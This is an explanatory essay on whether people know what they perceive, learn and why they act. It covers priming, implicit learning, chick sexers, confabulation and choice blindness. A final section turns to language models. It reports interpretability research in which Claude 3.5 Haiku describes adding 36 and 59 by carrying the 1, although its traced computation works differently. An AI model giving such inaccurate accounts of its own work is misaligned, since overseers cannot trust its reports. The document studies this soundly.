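To show that priming goes beyond what people can report, researchers have to convert the priming effect and people's direct answers into the same measure of sensitivity and find that sensitivity is higher for priming. Meyen and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of Dehaene's experiment and reanalysed 15 influential studies, and concluded that many of these studies do not support the usual interpretation. They do not deny that unconscious priming exists. Priming is real, but it is unclear whether it depends on information that people could not have used to answer the question.

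### Unaware, unsure, or unaware of seeing

People who deny seeing something but still answer correctly could have perceived it *without awareness*, meaning they had no experience of it. They could have perceived it *without confidence*, meaning they could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Or they could have perceived it *without knowing that they perceived it*, as Armstrong thought his driver did. Researchers often move from one of these conclusions to another, but the objection about cautious criteria affects each conclusion differently.

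The problem most weakens the case for perception without awareness, because people may deny seeing something they experienced faintly. Tests that avoid this problem have found little or no sign of perception without awareness in healthy people. GY's judgements of stationary patterns are still a serious candidate, but only if Michel and Lau are right that his strict criterion is perceptual.

The evidence for perception without confidence is stronger, at least in GY. His bets were as high on his blind side as on his good side, so general caution cannot explain why they matched his accuracy less closely on the blind side. The difference is one of degree, though, and healthy people's bets matched their accuracy about as closely as they could.

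People can perceive something without knowing that they perceive it, whoever is right about blindsight. If Michel and Lau are right, GY perceives some patterns without experiencing them, and has no direct way of knowing on a given trial that he has. If Phillips is right, GY consciously sees them and sincerely says that he does not. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* interprets blindsight in this second way, as awareness of a stimulus without awareness of that awareness. On a weaker reading, which is also possible, GY half suspects that he sees something, and when he denies seeing it he means only that it is nothing like normal sight.

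The woman watching for flashes may be in a similar position. If a faint flash produces no more activity than noise often does, she cannot tell whether she has seen a flash by concentrating harder. This resembles Williamson's example of the cold morning, in which someone could feel cold without being in a position to know it.

These results do not yet refute the KK principle, because seeing something is not the same as knowing about it. A woman who picks the right interval 76 per cent of the time could easily have been wrong, so she does not know which interval had the flash and has no knowledge to be unaware of. A counterexample would need someone who is nearly always right but still thinks she is guessing. DB came close in his first sessions, when he was as surprised by his success as Radford's examinee was by his. GY has sometimes been right more than 90 per cent of the time, but he is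 a worse example because after years of experiments he knows how good his guesses are. He can work out from his record that his latest answer is probably correct, much as an outside observer would.

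## Can people learn a rule without knowing that they have learned it?

People who have picked up a rule that nobody taught them, as children do when they learn to talk, may be more likely to know something while thinking that they are guessing. A four-year-old English speaker says "big red ball" rather than "red big ball" without knowing why. Three well-known experiments imitate this kind of learning with artificial rules.

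### Strings of letters with a hidden grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may occur and in what order. He then told them that the strings followed rules, but not what they were, and asked them to pick out new strings that followed the same rules. They did better than chance but could not state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar implicitly. In later versions of the experiment, people typically get 60 to 70 per cent of the strings right, where guessing would give 50.

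Suppose every string starts with T, continues with any number of S's and then an X, and either stops there or adds two V's. TX, TSSX and TSXVV are grammatical, and TVSX is not. Someone who could not state this rule might still have noticed that V never comes straight after T, which is enough to reject TVSX. If the experimenter makes the wrong strings at random, most of them contain a pair of letters that the rule never produces, so people who remember pairs can do well without knowing the rule. They would wrongly accept strings like TXVVV, which breaks the rule even though every pair in it is legal.

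David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that many experiments on implicit learning ask people for the wrong information. If people were using pairs of letters to classify strings, their failure to state the grammar does not show whether they were aware of those pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested which pairs people could recognise. In their third experiment, this explicit knowledge of pairs was enough to account for how well people usually classify strings. People may sometimes learn more than pairs, but their scores are no longer evidence of it. If they learned only pairs, they do not know the grammar, so they are not an example of people who know it without realising it.

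### An asterisk that moves in a repeating order

In a 1987 experiment by Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer, an asterisk appeared above one of four positions on a screen, and people pressed the matching key as fast as they could. They were not told that the positions followed a repeating sequence of ten. People got faster with practice, and Frensch and Miner (1994) report that they slowed down reliably when random positions replaced the sequence, so they had learned something about the order as well as how to press the keys. But when they had to recall the sequence or predict the next position, their answers did not always show that they were aware of it. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, also learned the sequence.

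As with the grammar, people could have learned much less than the whole sequence. C is followed by B two times out of three, and someone who knew only which position most often follows which could predict where half of the asterisks would appear. Someone who kept track of the last two positions could predict nine out of ten, because only the pair C B can be followed by two different positions. She would not need to know that the sequence has ten steps, or even that it repeats.

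In *The emergence of explicit knowledge during the early phase of learning*, Perruchet, Bigand and Benoit-Gonin call the evidence for unconscious learning in this task "ambiguous at best". Results from the patients do not settle the question, because the patients forget quickly. A patient might have noticed part of the pattern and forgotten it before anyone asked, but kept the skill he gained from practice.

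### Managing a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simple computer simulations. In the best known, the player manages a sugar factory. Each month she chooses how many workers to employ, and she tries to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. If we count output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, the program works out each month's output as

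output = 2 × workers − last month's output,

and then randomly adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves the result alone. This makes the factory confusing to run. Leaving out the random part, if last month's output was 6,000 tons, 900 workers will produce 12,000 tons this month, and the same 900 workers will produce 6,000 the month after. The player does best by choosing a number halfway between last month's output and the target. After 6,000 tons that would be 750 workers, and since she can hire only in hundreds, she should take 700 or 800.

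Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control. If players had improved by discovering the halfway rule, their answers should have improved too. They may instead have remembered what worked, such as hiring 700 workers after a month of 6,000 tons, much as Logan's typists remember particular movements.

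In some experiments, the people who controlled the factory best even gave the worst answers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, found a simpler explanation for this apparently strong evidence of two separate kinds of learning. A good manager keeps output near the target and so meets few different situations, while a bad one sees output swing between extremes. If a question is about what would happen after a month of 2,000 tons, the bad manager may have seen it happen, but the good manager never has and so cannot report it. This explains the differences between people better than it explains why practice did not improve their answers, since even a good manager should meet a few new situations as she keeps playing.

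### Knowing the rule and knowing that a string fits it

All three experiments asked people about the rule, but someone can know that a case fits a rule without knowing the rule. An adult English speaker knows that "red big ball" is wrong, and knows that she knows it, even if she has never heard of a rule about adjective order. Someone who has memorised Reber's strings might likewise be sure that TSXVV is grammatical without being able to say why. She would not know the rule, or at least could not state it, but she would have second-order knowledge about the string.

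On Dienes and Perner's theory, a learner can also lack second-order knowledge about a string, representing that it is grammatical without representing that she *knows* it is. She would then sort the string correctly but believe she was guessing. To find out whether this happens, experimenters have to ask how confident she is in each answer, which they can do without mentioning the rule.

### Two ways to use confidence

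Researchers who follow this account use two tests. Under the guessing criterion, a learner has unconscious knowledge if she does better than chance on the answers she calls guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, she has it if she does better than chance overall but is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Here are two imaginary learners who have each classified 100 strings, half of them grammatical.

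| Correct answers | "Guessing" | "Fairly sure" | "Certain" | Guessing criterion | Zero-correlation criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 26 of 40 (65%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | passes | fails |
| Ben | never says this | 33 of 50 (66%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | does not pass | passes |

Ann seems to have some knowledge that she takes for guesswork, since someone tossing a coin would get 26 or more out of 40 right only about one time in 25. She also recognises some of her knowledge, since she is nearly always right when she feels certain. Ben never thinks he is guessing, so the guessing criterion detects no unconscious knowledge in him. He rightly believes that he has learned something, but his confidence does not indicate which of his answers are right. The two tests detect different failures of second-order knowledge, and a person can show either without the other.

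Learners of artificial grammars have met the guessing criterion, getting around 60 per cent of answers right when they said they were guessing. But they may have called weak hunches guesses because they set a high threshold for reporting confidence. The zero-correlation criterion is less affected by this problem because it depends on whether learners are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, not on how sure they must be before they say they are confident.

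But the zero-correlation criterion relies on finding no correlation between confidence and accuracy, and experimenters can easily miss one that exists. Suppose that a learner gets 65 per cent right and can tell perfectly how strong her evidence is for each string. By the usual calculation in signal detection theory, she should be right about 73 per cent of the time on the half of the strings she feels surer about, and 57 per cent on the other half. With 50 strings in each half, that difference would fail to be statistically reliable more than half the time, so she would often appear unaware of her knowledge. Experimenters can reduce the problem by testing many people on many strings.

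As with the faint flashes, even a clear pass would not refute the KK principle unless the learner really knew some of the answers. Ann's 26 correct guesses could come from a slight leaning towards the right answer on all 40 strings, in which case she knew none of them. Or she could have known 12 and guessed the other 28, getting half of those right. She would then resemble Radford's examinee on the 12 strings, with reliable memories that she mistook for guesses. Showing her the same strings again would help to distinguish the two. If she knew 12 and guessed the rest afresh, she would repeat her earlier answer about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent if she had only the slight leaning.

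### Awareness tests that are too small

Many experiments give people a short recognition test at the end, rather than asking about confidence, and conclude that the learning was unconscious if the scores are not reliably better than chance. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this practice in research on contextual cuing, in which people search for a T among many L's. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually come to find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards they look at old and new arrangements and say which they have seen before.

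Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests from 73 studies. People did reliably better than chance in 21.5 per cent of the analyses. If nobody had been aware, luck should have produced such a result in at most 5 per cent. In the 96 analyses that gave enough detail, people scored on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance. An experiment needs about 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the median experiment had 16, which reduces the chance to about 21 per cent. The typical experiment would therefore have missed the effect about four times in five, which is roughly how often the analyses found no reliable sign of awareness.

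When Vadillo and colleagues left out every study that had found awareness, the average was still above chance (0.16). Publication bias does not seem to explain the results either, because longer tests were more likely to find awareness. But they also ran an analysis that can measure evidence for the absence of awareness. Most studies gave weak evidence of no awareness and none gave strong evidence of it, while some gave strong evidence of awareness. This suggests that most of the experiments were too small to show whether people were aware of what they had learned.

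According to Vadillo and colleagues, people seem to learn only a few of the arrangements. This is their answer to defenders of unconscious learning, who might say that such faint awareness could not explain a large improvement in speed. Someone who recognises two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guesses about the rest will, on average, call seven of the repeated arrangements "old", along with six of the 12 new ones. A test with one trial for each arrangement would barely detect that difference, while the search task measures speed over hundreds of trials.

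### How selection creates unaware learners

When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often check whether the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test learned too. They nearly always did. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) argues that the method would produce this apparent evidence of learning without awareness even if everyone were aware.

If 100 people have all consciously learned the same two of the 12 repeated arrangements and no others, each will get those two right on a test of 24 arrangements and guess on the other 22, so the average score will be 13. By chance, about 42 of them will score 12 or lower. A researcher who classifies those 42 as unaware will find that they sped up as much as everyone else, because they learned the same two arrangements, and will wrongly report 42 unconscious learners.

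Real people differ in how much they learn, but the same thing happens. An awareness score is partly awareness and partly luck, and people with the lowest scores have usually been unlucky as well as less aware. Their bad luck does not carry over to their reaction times, which therefore lie closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores, and we measure each score in standard deviations from its average, then the expected performance is

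performance = *r* × awareness.

In Shanks's example, the correlation between awareness and performance (*r*) is 0.28. The quarter of people with the lowest awareness scores are about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, so they should be only about 0.36 standard deviations below average on performance. In his simulation of 200 people, performance scores averaged 101 overall and still averaged 64 among those who scored zero or less on awareness. Vadillo and colleagues got a similar result from a simulation in which a single memory produced both scores. The average gain in speed was 100 milliseconds, and the "unaware" people gained about 70.

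A second awareness test would expose the mistake. People who are really unaware should score at chance again, but the 42 unlucky learners would average 13.

Researchers dispute how much regression matters in actual experiments. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, use simulations to argue that Shanks overestimates its effect. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends his criticism. The size of the artefact depends on how noisy the awareness test is, so it will be small in some experiments and large in others. A study that never measured the noise cannot assume the artefact is small. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose counting people as unaware only if there is positive evidence that they lack the knowledge, not just because there is no evidence that they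 have it. The 42 learners would be harder to misclassify this way, since a score of 12 out of 24 is weak evidence either way.

The guessing criterion also involves selection, because the researcher keeps only the answers that a learner calls guesses. In *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*, Dienes considers Shanks's objection in relation to this kind of selection. If Ann sometimes carelessly calls an answer a guess when she was fairly sure of it, some of her conscious knowledge will be counted as guessing and raise the accuracy of her "guesses". In a 2025 conference talk, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer similarly argued that, in perception experiments, discarding the trials on which people report seeing the stimulus clearly can leave trials on which they were still quite able to detect it.

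### Chick sexers and plane spotters

A popular story seems to be a much better example than any laboratory task, because the people in it are almost always right. Eagleman (2011) gives the usual version in *The mystery of expertise*. Hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, and experts can do this at a glance but cannot say what they see. They train apprentices by watching them sort chicks and saying yes or no. Eagleman adds that British plane spotters in the Second World War could tell British aircraft from German ones but could not explain how, so they had to train others the same way. He gives no source for the claim about the spotters.

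*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide whether a chick is male or female. One sexer had heard a colleague say, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (Horsey, 2002, quoted in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, Last Word on Nothing).

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked expert chick sexers what they looked at, beginning with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson circled the part that mattered on photographs of 18 chicks. It was a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. The researchers saw that the bead was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and when Carlson saw a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was the one to look for.

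They then showed the photographs to 36 students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks. These people got 60.5 per cent right. Half of them spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where the bead was and what shapes to look for, and then got 84 per cent right. The others tried again without the sheet and did not improve. Five professional sexers got 72 per cent on the same photographs. Before reading the sheet, the beginners mostly found different pictures hard from the experts (a correlation of 0.21), but afterwards they largely found the same ones hard (0.82). This is the best evidence that the experts were using the shape of the bead, because beginners using some other method could have matched the experts' score but would probably not have made the same mistakes.

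The beginners had not become experts in a minute. The photographs showed rare and difficult types. Professionals get more than 98 per cent right with live chicks, whose beads they can squeeze to see the shape better, and they also have to learn to open the vent quickly without hurting the chick. The shape rule also does not cover every case. The professionals said that they spent years learning unusual "types", and they may well have recognised those by matching a chick to remembered examples, without being able to say what the examples had in common. The colleague who saw "nothing there" could have been looking at one of these.

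The story is right that sexers learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked them, and none of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram. Their teachers did not use the shape rule, but that does not mean nobody could put it into words. The work also took attention, since four of the five said they could not think about anything else while sexing a chick. There is no comparable study of plane spotters. However, Biederman and Shiffrar show that one sentence about turret shape can teach people to tell two groups of tanks apart, so at least some of what people use to recognise military vehicles can be put into words.

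Even if the popular story were entirely true, it would not be a counterexample to the KK principle. Hatcheries kept records of the sexers' accuracy, and one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so the sexers knew how good they were. When a sexer put an ordinary male chick in the left-hand tray, she knew that it was male and knew that she knew it, whether or not she could have said how.

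## How accurate are people's reports of why and how they acted?

A chick sexer who says she has no idea how she tells the chicks apart may know more than she realizes, but she isn't inventing an explanation. Most people who are asked why they did something give a reason at once, and it can be as wrong as the ball catchers' accounts of their own gaze. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or processes confabulation. If confabulation is common, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why she acted.

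### Detergent and stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the best-known case that confabulation is common. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to steer a later answer. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

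When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these answers showed insight. They estimated how many students each pair had influenced and compared that with how many claimed an influence. For some target words nobody claimed one, and for another the number who did was more than double the estimate.

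In a second experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

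### The same answers from people who were not there

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because of the people may have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there. If so, an outsider who knows only the situation should give much the same explanation.

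Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who saw no application, predicted how such details would affect their own judgments.

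| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other three ratings, participants were mostly wrong, in the same way as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

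Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that agreement with observers is a confounded test. If a stranger hits a man, anyone can predict that he will dislike the stranger and why, but he may still know the reason at first hand. People and observers can therefore agree because both are right. Shared mistakes are harder to explain this way, as in the case of the beginners and expert chick sexers who found the same photographs difficult. However, each of these correlations compares only five details, and a correlation based on five points must reach about 0.88 to be statistically reliable, so the low figures for accuracy are very uncertain.

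### Asking one person about a difference between groups

A more basic problem is that each woman read only one version of the application, so she could not compare her rating with the one she would have given after reading the other version. The "real effect" of the spilled coffee was the difference between the average ratings of women who read about it and women who did not. The detergent study has the same problem. If 20 students in every 100 named the target after learning the pair, about ten of them would have named it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" could be the true reason for those ten, but neither the students nor the researchers could tell which ten.

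In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that denied participants access to them. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, made the same point with a mock recipe for "proving that people lack self-insight": deceive people, vary something between groups, then ask each person to name what was varied. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the women had access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's claim is unfalsifiable, which seems too harsh, because participants could have turned out to be more accurate than observers.

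Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factor they varied was often only one cause among several, so people may have been right to think something else mattered more. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

Another difficulty with the stocking study is that position may not have caused the shoppers' choices, as Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers may have gone from left to right using the rule "if the next one is as good, take the next one". This rule favours the pair on the right, but a shopper who followed it would be correct to deny that she had picked a pair for its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more broadly that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people may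 be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process.

Why, then, did nobody report the rule? A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks suggests that identical stockings make confabulation likely, because there is no good reason to prefer one, so any reason a shopper gives will be false. Judging introspection by the stockings would then be like judging colour vision in near darkness. That is a fair objection to any estimate of how often people confabulate. But people in dim light usually notice that they can't make out colours. The shoppers could have said that they saw no difference, yet they apparently did not notice that they had no good reason to give.

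### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran an experiment in which they knew that some of the participants' explanations were false. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

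People noticed the swap immediately only 13 per cent of the time. Including suspicions they voiced later, they detected about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much detail and confidence as their real choices. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

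Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it with jam and tea. Shoppers chose a jam or tea, which was secretly swapped before they tasted or smelled it again. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Some people may notice a swap and be too polite to say so, but McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, report that the effect remains when researchers take social pressures and attention into account.

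The man who liked earrings may have forgotten which of two strangers he had picked a few seconds earlier. He could then have looked at the photograph in his hand and truthfully said what he found attractive about it. In that case he made a mistake of memory before he made one of introspection. Even so, if he had tried to recall how he chose, he might have noticed that earrings had nothing to do with it. His explanation seems to have come from the photograph rather than from a memory of choosing.

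Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with a trained interviewer who guided people back through the moment of choosing, without suggesting what they might find. People detected 80 per cent of the swaps with this guidance and 33 per cent without it. Going over a choice slowly probably also strengthens the memory of the chosen face, so the result is better evidence that people can recover *what* they chose than *why*. But it does show that people can miss a swap because of how researchers question them.

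### Saying thoughts aloud as they come

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people's reports are reliable when they say what they are already thinking as they do a task. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two" without changing how she does the calculation. If she also has to explain why she is using that method, she must think about something she otherwise wouldn't, which may change how she works. A report from memory is reliable only if she gives it straight away, before she fills the gaps with guesses.

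Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best checked part of this in 2011 by combining 94 studies. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, although it tended to slow them down. Having to explain themselves often improved their performance. This is good evidence that thinking aloud leaves the thinking largely undisturbed, but it does not show that people report all of their thinking, because they can say aloud only what they attend to. For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but cannot say how they remembered it.

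Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know a good deal about what is on their minds, including their sensations, their plans and what they are attending to, but deny that this amounts to knowing how one thought leads to another. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many got stuck until Maier, wandering about the room, casually set one cord moving. They soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have done so, but that does not explain how he reached the solution or why it came to him just then.

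### Working out from choices what mattered

Researchers can avoid comparing groups by giving each person many choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. In another study, participants chose between real films.

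Suppose a woman choosing between homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. One home scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its value to her is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9, or about 0.56. Another scores 0.8 and 0.2, which gives it a value of 0.64, so she should choose it. From 100 choices, a computer can estimate the weights that best predict her decisions. The models also allowed for shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. Morris and colleagues then compared the estimated weights with each person's own account of how much each attribute had mattered.

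The correlation between the two averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Given a description of the task, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Around half of the people choosing homes had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent reported the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

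Morris and colleagues also compared people's reports with those of observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices one person had made and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. Observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Observers of a similar age and background did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves. Both results are evidence against the explanation that people drew on general beliefs about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home", instead of observing how they chose.

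The conditions were close to ideal for accurate self-reports, because the table named every attribute and people had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Someone who decides to take the biggest home each time can remember that decision, and Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know their own intentions better than observers do. Nobody had to report a hidden influence, such as a home's position in the table. People may therefore know how much they cared about the attributes they deliberately compared, and still know nothing about what else affected their choices.

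### Measuring how well confidence follows accuracy

Researchers more often ask people how confident they are in each answer than how they reached it. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. It is difficult to compare between people, because someone who does better at the task also has stronger evidence to base her confidence on.

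Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a solution in 2012, a measure called meta-d′. It is the sensitivity (d′) an ideal observer would need for their confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's ratings do. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ shows how much of the evidence behind her answers is also available when she rates her confidence.

Suppose a woman has to say which of two patterns she saw. Her sensitivity (d′) is 1 and she has no bias, so she is right 69 per cent of the time. She rates half her answers "more confident" and the other half "less confident".

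| meta-d′/d′ | Right when more confident | Right when less confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 62% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% |

If her ratio is 0.7, her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.7. It does not mean that she knows how well she is doing 70 per cent of the time. People who have learned a rule meet the zero-correlation criterion if their ratio is 0. The ratio can also go above 1, for example when someone presses the wrong key and realises a moment later. Someone with a ratio of 1 may still have no idea how she tells the patterns apart, so the ratio cannot show whether her explanations are true.

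### Do people look inward or interpret themselves?

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about our own thoughts and decisions much as we learn about other people's thoughts and decisions, by interpreting evidence. We have more evidence about ourselves, because we notice our own inner speech, mental images and feelings. But on his view we never observe our decisions directly. We interpret ourselves so quickly that it feels like looking inward, and when the evidence is misleading we confabulate without noticing any difference.

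Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a form of direct access to one's own beliefs. They propose that a simple mechanism in the mind takes a belief, such as that it is raining, and produces the belief that one has it. They grant that people use theories to explain *why* they acted, so they can accept Nisbett and Wilson's findings about explanations. But they deny that people need to interpret themselves to know what they believe.

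Carruthers replies that people are also wrong about which attitudes they have. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, in which a planted student argued school pupils out of their views on bussing children to integrate schools. Many pupils then "remembered" having held their new opinion all along, although they knew the researchers could check. But they may have been right about their current views and wrong only about what they had believed a week or two earlier, which is more a failure of memory than of direct access.

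The advantage that Morris and colleagues found fits either theory, because a woman who says "too small" to herself as she rejects a home has evidence that no observer has, even if she must interpret it. Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a subtle visual cue changes how people choose in a way they could not predict. If people could still report the change, their accuracy would be hard to explain without introspection.

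Both sides usually assume that people can at least report their current experience, but Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this. Many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, but if they keep their eyes fixed on a point while someone slowly brings in a playing card from the side, they usually can't identify the card until it is almost straight ahead. Careful people also disagree about whether thinking feels like anything beyond inner speech and images. Schwitzgebel concludes that we know the objects around us better than we know our experience of them.

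People may have misjudged how clearly they see the scene because they were answering a general question about their vision. Whenever they wonder whether part of the scene is clear, they look at that part and see it clearly. This gives them a false theory of how vision works, which they then report as if they had observed it. Schwitzgebel's examples cast much less doubt on simple reports such as "my foot hurts".

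### Which reports to trust

A report is more trustworthy if the person paid attention to what she is reporting. Someone choosing a home can say whether she thought about traffic, but not whether the order of the items in the table affected her. Asking promptly also helps, but it isn't enough, since people in the photograph experiment answered within seconds and still gave inaccurate reports.

Questions to a shopper should be about the content of her thoughts, such as "What were you comparing?", and not about the mechanism that produced them. An experiment is needed to answer "Would you have chosen another pair if we had moved them?", and anything she says about it is a prediction.

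Finally, the person's report should agree with an independent measure, and agree more closely than the guess of an observer who has only seen what she did. Otherwise she may just be applying a theory that happens to be right. The measure can also be wrong. In their models, Morris and colleagues assumed that people gave each feature the same weight in all 100 choices, so a woman who stopped caring about kitchens halfway through might describe her choices truthfully and still get a lower accuracy score.

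## Can a language model describe how it does a task?

Researchers can look inside a language model, whereas nobody could look inside the shoppers to see why they chose the stockings on the right. A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and changes those numbers step by step as they pass through a stack of layers. It uses the final numbers to calculate how likely each possible next token is. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The program then adds a token to the text and runs again. Training adjusts the model until it predicts text well, and along the way the model develops methods for tasks such as adding and rhyming that nobody programmed in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its own developers find these methods inscrutable.

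When someone asks a model how it got an answer, the model runs further forward passes to continue the text, which includes the question and the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees that these passes use whatever produced the answer. They could produce a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone, as a stranger could. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong, because a mechanism called attention lets each pass use numbers the model computed for earlier parts of the text. An explanation could therefore draw on what led to the answer, though it doesn't have to.

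### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a second network that imitates the model using "features", many of which respond to something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others.

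For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arriving at "near 92". The other handles only the last digits, using what looks like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is correct. As long as the rough estimate is off by less than five, the last digit is enough to determine the answer.

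At school, people learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Neither path includes carrying the 1. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues' map describes the imitation network, not Claude itself, and they get a satisfying map for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. So they also altered features in Claude. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path is real. It is harder to rule out another process that the map misses, since the researchers say they have captured only a small part of what the model does.

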